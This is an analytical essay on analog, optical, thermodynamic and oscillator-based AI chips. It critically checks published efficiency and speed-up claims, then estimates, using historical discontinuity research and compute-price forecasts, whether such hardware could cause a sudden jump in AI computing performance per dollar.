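Most of the energy would go to conversions between light and electricity. By Murmann's formula, a column of 1,000 products with 4-bit inputs needs about 9 effective bits, which takes 1.15 picojoules per reading. Four arrays with 1,000 outputs each would then need about 260 watts for their analog-to-digital converters alone. That fits within the planned power, but converters this fast usually use much more energy per reading than the formula gives.

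Memory would limit the chip even more severely in decode. If Neurophos used memory as fast as Rubin's, at 22 trillion bytes per second, the chip could fetch 44 trillion 4-bit weights per second. To keep its optical arrays busy, it would have to use each weight for about 5,300 tokens before replacing it. The company therefore aims the chip at prefill, where a long prompt or several prompts together can supply that many tokens. Mass production is several years away.

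Tsinghua University's *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* reports a far higher efficiency of 74,800 TOPS/W for a vision chip. The chip's speed is 4,600 TOPS, which implies a power draw of only 0.06 watts. Light from the scene does the first part of the calculation as it spreads out from a finely patterned surface. The currents from the detectors then go straight into analog circuits, so no converter has to digitise the whole image.

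A press report from Tsinghua University, *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster*, compares the chip with Nvidia's A100 on certain tasks. But the A100 peaks at 624 TOPS at 8 bits without sparsity, so the optical chip's raw rate is only about seven times as high. The rest of the 3,000-fold difference must come from the A100 running far below its peak, as GPUs do on very small jobs. The report says the chip can't immediately replace those in computers or smartphones, and suggests using it in wearable devices, cars and factories instead.

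### Random samples from noise

Thermal noise limits the precision of other analog circuits, but thermodynamic computers use it as a source of random numbers. Their basic component can be a probabilistic bit, a circuit that flips randomly between 0 and 1. Its input voltage sets the fraction of time it spends at 1.

Connecting these bits makes some combinations more likely than others. Each combination has an energy, and its probability is proportional to e^(−energy), with the energy in units of *kT*. Suppose two bits have an energy of 0 when they agree and 2 when they differ. The states 00 and 11 then each have a weight of 1, and 01 and 10 each have 0.135. In the long run, the circuit spends 44% of its time in each matching state and 6% in each of the others. The chip takes a sample by reading the bits.

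Reading the bits gives 0s and 1s directly, so this design needs no precise analog-to-digital converter. It still needs a way to set the strength of every connection, and the chip has to wait between readings for the bits to change, or successive samples will be almost the same.

Extropic and Normal Computing are developing chips of this kind. According to *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, Normal Computing sent its CN101 chip for manufacture in August 2025, and Extropic is giving early customers access to its Z1. Both companies claim energy savings of up to a thousandfold. Although its author co-wrote a paper in favour of physics-based chips, the essay describes these claims as more like goals, because each company chose its own tasks and baselines and there is no independent benchmark.

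Another start-up, Unconventional AI, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers that approach the energy efficiency of the brain. It had no product at the time.

A language model makes little use of random sampling. For each token, the Qwen model from the first section does about 15 billion operations to calculate the probabilities and then makes one random choice. Even if a thermodynamic chip made that choice using no energy, the total energy would hardly change. These chips would therefore need different models, most of whose computation is sampling.

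### Coupled oscillators

Oscillators can also help multiply vectors by matrices. In *Frequency Synchronization Circuit Model for Analog Vector-Matrix Multiplication in the Frequency Domain*, Lee, Habermehl and colleagues (2026) represent each product of a weight and an input by the frequency of one oscillator. When resistors connect the oscillators strongly enough, all the oscillators settle on the same frequency, whose square is the average of the squares of the original frequencies.

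For the first output of the small layer, the products are 8 and 5. If the square of each frequency represents a product, the oscillators start at √8 = 2.83 and √5 = 2.24 gigahertz, then synchronise at 2.55 gigahertz. Squaring this gives 6.5, the average of 8 and 5, and multiplying by the number of oscillators, two, gives their sum, 13.

Lee and colleagues analyse this circuit mathematically and simulate eight oscillators, but they haven't built it. They also leave out the converter that would turn each weight and input into a control voltage representing their product. The part they model therefore does the addition, but much of the multiplication would happen in the converter, which they haven't designed.

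### A simulated thousandfold speed-up

Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware*, simulate an analog processor for an energy-based model. Such a model gives every combination of values an energy, with low energies for combinations that resemble its training data. It generates new data by moving each value towards lower energy and adding a random kick:

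**new value = old value − step × slope + √(2 × step) × random number**

If the energy is *x*² ÷ 2, the slope at *x* = 2 is 2. With a step of 0.1, the value moves to 1.8 and then receives a random kick with a typical size of 0.45. After many such steps, the values follow the probabilities that the energies define.

The simulated processor gets its randomness from errors in writing to analog memory. Each time the chip writes a number, the value it stores is a random one near the target. The memory arrays then multiply by these values where they are stored, and small digital processors beside the arrays handle the remaining steps.

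The test model consists of 6,144 copies of a network with five layers of 256 neurons. Each copy keeps its latest 512 samples, and the model takes up 10 GB. Dalgaty and colleagues timed two operations on it. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Operation | Nvidia A100 | Google TPU v6e | Simulated analog chip | Speed-up over A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one new sample of the neurons | 41 ms | 3,186 ms | 0.021 ms | 1,950 |
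| Update all the weights | 14 ms | 3,258 ms | 0.788 ms | 18 |

Dalgaty and colleagues write that the analog chip does both operations at least 1,000 times faster than either digital chip, but it does the second only 18 times faster than the A100. A program that does each operation once would take 55 milliseconds on the A100 and 0.81 milliseconds on the analog chip, which is 68 times faster.

The digital baselines also look poorly tuned. An A100 has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 to 2 trillion bytes per second, depending on the version, so it could read the entire 10 GB model in 5 or 6 milliseconds, but it took 41 milliseconds to draw a sample. If better software needed to read the model only once per sample, the speed-up would shrink from 1,950-fold to between 240-fold and 300-fold. The TPU v6e is much newer than the A100 but was 78 times slower at one operation and 233 times slower at the other,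 which suggests that the program is poorly suited to TPUs.

The simulation counts the converters and digital processors, but its assumptions about the memory are generous. It assumes that each cell can hold a 16-bit number, whereas the weights on the IBM–Micron flash chip have between 3 and 4 effective bits. A 10 GB memory would need 5 billion of these cells. If they were packed as densely as on IBM's 64-tile phase-change chip, they would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, the area of 14 of the largest dies.

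The cells would also wear out quickly. The model rewrites its weights after every sample, about once every 0.81 milliseconds, so it would reach a million writes, the most that Syed and colleagues tested, in less than 14 minutes. The processor would therefore need memory that lasts far longer.

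## Whether analog hardware would cause a sudden jump in computing performance

If analog chips succeed, computing could become much cheaper in a single step, or its price could start to fall faster than before. A single step would be much harder to forecast, because past prices would show little sign of it.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. Suppose a technology improves by two units a year and stands at 600 units. Five years later, a new product reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier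 trend.

The survey covered 38 trends, and 12 of them had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so that share, about a third, is more like an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. The two AI trends, image recognition and computer chess, had no jumps of even ten years.

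For a technology that grows by a steady percentage, the measure becomes:

**years of progress = ln(gain) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)**

The performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 49% a year. At that rate, a product 100 times better per dollar would equal 11.5 years of progress (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.49), just enough for a moderate discontinuity. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate, 36% and 66%, it would equal 15 and 9 years respectively.

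A large discontinuity, equal to a century of progress at the previous rate, is out of reach because at 49% growth a year it would require a gain of about 2 × 10¹⁷ times. In a field that improves this fast, even an enormous gain equals relatively few years of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times that of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity of about 7,000 years. On the trend for AI chips, the same 2,250-fold gain would equal 19 years of progress.

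Digital chips will also keep improving while engineers turn an analog prototype into a product. At 49% a year, their performance per dollar would grow 7.3-fold in five years, and a hundredfold analog lead would shrink to less than 14-fold. The table shows how many years of digital progress an analog chip's lead would equal on the day it went on sale.

| Gain over today's digital chips | On sale now | On sale in five years | On sale in ten years |
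|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.8 years | 0.8 years | Behind digital |
| 100× | 11.5 years | 6.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000× | 17 years | 12 years | 7 years |

In the table, the analog design stays the same during the wait. If it instead improved by 20% a year, the hundredfold lead would still be 34-fold after five years, or about 9 years of progress.

### Jumps in one measure only

A technology can jump on one measure and barely move on another. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.7 per trend in all other measures. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar.

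The most impressive claims for analog chips are about energy, which is a small part of the cost of computing. By Ho and colleagues' figures, buying an H100 and running it for five years costs $33,000. An analog chip with the same price and speed that used a hundredth of the energy would lower that to $30,030, a 9% saving worth about three months of progress. Energy efficiency matters more to a company that can't get enough power. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and more efficient chips would let the company do more computing in an existing one.

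The seller might also keep much of the gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Gun makers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the better gun would cost far more. Similarly, if an analog chip did 100 times as much work and its maker charged 20 times as much, buyers would get only a fivefold gain per dollar, or four years of progress. Competition might lower the price later, which would spread the gain over time. AI Impacts presents the argument as theoretical and doesn't know how well history supports it.

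The history of flight suggests how a jump could happen anyway. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

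Analog chips could similarly improve for years in microphones and sensors, then become large and accurate enough for a leading language model, so that all those gains would appear at once. But analog chips don't yet have a clear cost advantage, whereas planes were already much faster than ships. A trillion-weight model would need about 240 IBM–Micron dies, compared with four B200s.

A lasting change in the rate of progress may be more likely than a single leap. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If analog chips matched digital ones in performance per dollar and then doubled it every year, they would have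 a tenfold lead after about eight years without a sudden jump.

### From prototype to product

GPUs had an easier start in AI than analog chips would, because Nvidia already made them in large numbers for video games and researchers could buy them in shops. VentureBeat's *How AI is decommoditizing the chip industry* reports that many people date the turning point for deep learning to 2009, when researchers began to treat the GPU as a computing device. The best-known early result was AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on GPUs in 2012. According to Grace, even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in its competition, though that trend covered only two years.

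Google's first TPU is a better candidate for a jump. It was 15 times as fast as one die of Nvidia's K80, a gain equal to 6.8 years of progress at 49% a year. The number of years depends on the assumed rate of progress, however. Grace (2017) found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that this had slowed to about every twelve years. At the slower rate, a 15-fold gain equals 14 years of progress.

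Outside buyers saw no such jump, because Google kept the chips for its own data centres. IEEE Spectrum's *Expect Deeper and Cheaper Machine Learning* notes that Google had used its accelerator cards for more than a year without revealing exactly what was on them. A jump can therefore happen inside one company without appearing in market prices. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 exceeded the first TPU's peak rate with its new tensor cores, which are digital matrix circuits that Nvidia could add to a GPU fairly easily. Rivals would find a new analog memory harder to copy, so an analog lead might last longer.

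AI Impacts points out that new software can spread to many machines at once, but that it usually replaces something only slightly worse. Chips can't spread that quickly because factories have to make each one. But a chip with a hundredfold advantage in performance per dollar wouldn't need a large market share to affect the average. If buyers spent 1% of their money on it, average performance per dollar would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times as high.

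That average includes all operations, even any that nobody can use. If analog chips suited only part of the work, digital chips would still have to do the rest. The next table applies Amdahl's law to cost, assuming that analog chips perform 100 times better per dollar.

| Share of spending on work that suits analog | Overall gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 3.9 |
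| 95% | 16.8 | 7.1 |
| 99.1% | 53 | 10 |

A hundredfold gain from analog chips would count as even a moderate discontinuity only if the chips suited more than 99% of the work. Training alone would probably keep the share of suitable work below that, since analog cells are much better at holding weights than at changing them. *We wouldn't build a GPU today* suggests that some unconventional chips may need other kinds of models, such as energy-based ones. The share could rise if developers adopted such models, but that would also take time.

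The first analog products would probably be only a little better than the digital chips they replaced. The best analog tiles measured so far are a little over twice as efficient as a B200 at its peak, and complete analog systems are less efficient than the tiles alone. A company that sold such a chip could improve it over several generations, and the gains would look like ordinary progress.

A new chip also needs software. In 2020 the analyst Linley Gwennap called the software for accelerators that compete with Nvidia's "weak", AIwire (2020) reported. Most AI frameworks relied on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and compatibility problems had held back both cloud companies and start-ups. His firm estimated that Nvidia's data-centre AI revenue had risen by 80% in the first half of that year. By then Nvidia had many well-funded rivals. AI chip start-ups had raised $1.5 billion in 2017,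 according to VentureBeat, and an analyst cited by EEJournal counted 130 companies designing AI accelerators.

Some analog designs require more work from programmers than others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Developers Turn to Analog for Neural Nets* distinguishes chips that run standard neural networks with the usual development tools from brain-like "neuromorphic" chips, which tend to need their own tools and are harder to sell. An analog in-memory chip can run a standard network, but the buyer may have to retrain or correct each model to account for noise.

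John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, argued in a talk reported by EEJournal that companies can introduce new designs faster for AI chips than for general-purpose computers, because AI chips don't have to run old machine code. At the same event, large users such as Alibaba and Facebook asked chip makers for benchmark scores and easy-to-use software.

Buyers who have already paid for GPUs have less reason to switch. A chip ten times better per dollar would match an H100 for a purchase price of $3,000, but running the H100 for another five years costs about as much, so replacing it would save nothing. At 100 times better, the price would fall to $300, and scrapping working GPUs would make sense if the new chips used little power. A hundredfold gain could therefore spread much faster than a tenfold one, though only as fast as factories could make the chips.

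### What forecasters expect

People who discussed AI hardware early on often expected specialisation to help first and less conventional technology to help later. Doug Burger of Microsoft told MIT Technology Review that AI chips would keep improving because engineers could specialise them further. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2019 Dally named specialised chips, less computation per task and analog designs as Nvidia's three main paths.

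The most detailed version comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 estimated when computing would be cheap enough to train AI that could transform the economy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Cotra expected chips specialised for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold over five to ten years, with a factor of about three from spending less of a chip's cost on communication and a factor of two from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. She thought exotic hardware, particularly optical computing, might eventually improve performance per dollar by several orders of magnitude.

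Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so computing per dollar would grow 32% a year. At that rate, her sixfold gain equals six and a half years of progress. She considered her price forecasts the least reliable part of her work, especially after 2040, and hadn't interviewed any hardware experts.

The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected prices to fall more slowly, halving every 4.1 years. Hadshar attributes the long-run difference mainly to disagreement over how likely something like optical computing was to succeed. Several teams mentioned such technology as a possible cause of a sudden fall in prices. But according to one team's summary, which Hadshar quotes, five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. By 2023, the best chips also already cost less per operation than the lower end of the tournament's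 90% interval for 2024.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also argued that she was too optimistic. It predicted that computing prices would halve every three to four years or more slowly, and gave only a 20% chance of a lasting speed-up over the following decades. A reply, which has held up better so far, argued that AI-specific chips, better networks and shorter number formats could beat the general trend for a while.

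A more recent forecast in an online discussion is that computing performance per dollar will grow about 1.4-fold a year until 2045, assuming that AGI doesn't arrive first. It combines a 25% yearly rise in performance per unit of chip area with a 10% yearly rise in the area a dollar buys, which would come partly from a fall in Nvidia's profit margin. Another participant objected that much transistor progress depends on growing investment, so it would slow if spending on AI chips stopped growing.

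These forecasts also change the size of an analog jump, because the same gain is worth more years when digital chips improve slowly.

| Forecast or measurement | Growth per year | Years of progress in a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 18% | 27 |
| Critic of Cotra | 19–26% | 20–27 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% | 17 |
| Online forecast to 2045 | 40% | 14 |
| Epoch AI, measured since 2023 | 49% | 11.5 |

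Forecasters have also disagreed about custom chips for AI. In one online exchange, a participant thought custom hardware could speed up a narrow AI application by 10 to 1,000 times. The participant cited gains of 1.5 times from good software libraries, 5 to 10 from GPUs, and another 15 to 30 from TPUs, which multiply to roughly 100 to 400. But the TPU figures already compare it with both CPUs and GPUs, so multiplying by the GPU gain counts that gain twice. Google measured the TPU as 29 times as fast as its CPU, and multiplying this by the software gain gives a total of about 44.

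In a separate exchange, someone offered to bet that the gain would be less than tenfold. The reply was that unusual hardware might save many orders of magnitude of energy but probably less of anything else. The tenfold limit is closer to the larger estimate than it looks, because it is relative to the chips that leading AI companies already use, while much of the larger gain comes from replacing CPUs. The person who gave the larger estimate agreed that there was less room for improvement over GPUs and TPUs, except in chips that can't be reprogrammed. Taalas has since built such a chip, and for a single user it is about nine times as fast as a B200 could be in theory.

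*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay that cites work from January 2026, is more pessimistic about unusual hardware. Its author expects conventional chips to win for the foreseeable future and progress to end in perhaps 30 years. Temperature, manufacturing differences and interference disturb the continuous signals that analog computing uses, and most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic. The author considers optics the most promising rival because one beam can carry many signals at once, although optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. The author is unsure of these conclusions.

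Past failures of analog chips are evidence against a sudden jump, but they aren't conclusive. Neural networks tolerate small errors, and many analog chips convert back to digital numbers between layers. Both facts weaken the essay's concern that errors grow as they pass through a system. Earlier analog chips also predate today's demand for low-precision language models.

A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki raises a different difficulty in *How much more progress can be made in AI hardware*. Two new designs that are each five times faster usually can't be combined into one that is 25 times faster. Analog chips, for example, can't add the savings from shorter digital numbers or sparsity to their own. A tenfold analog gain and a tenfold digital gain could therefore end up in competing products instead of combining into a hundredfold improvement.

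### More chips or better ones

Companies also get more computing by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, higher spending accounts for the other 1.68. (The two estimates cover slightly different periods, so the split is approximate.)

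| What grows | Growth per year | Time to tenfold | Time to hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| Spending on chips, implied | 1.68× | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| Computing power sold | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

A hundredfold analog gain would equal five years of growth in the computing power sold, and less than three years of growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs. If the chip took five years to reach the market, its lead would shrink to 14-fold, which equals less than three years of growth in the computing power sold. Five years of spending growth at the present rate would have nearly the same effect as that 14-fold lead, because it would raise spending 13-fold.

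But spending can't grow by 68% a year for long, because it would soon take up too much of the economy. Once spending levels off, the computing power sold will grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar. A hundredfold gain in performance per dollar would then again equal at least 11.5 years of growth, and more if digital chips were improving more slowly by that time.
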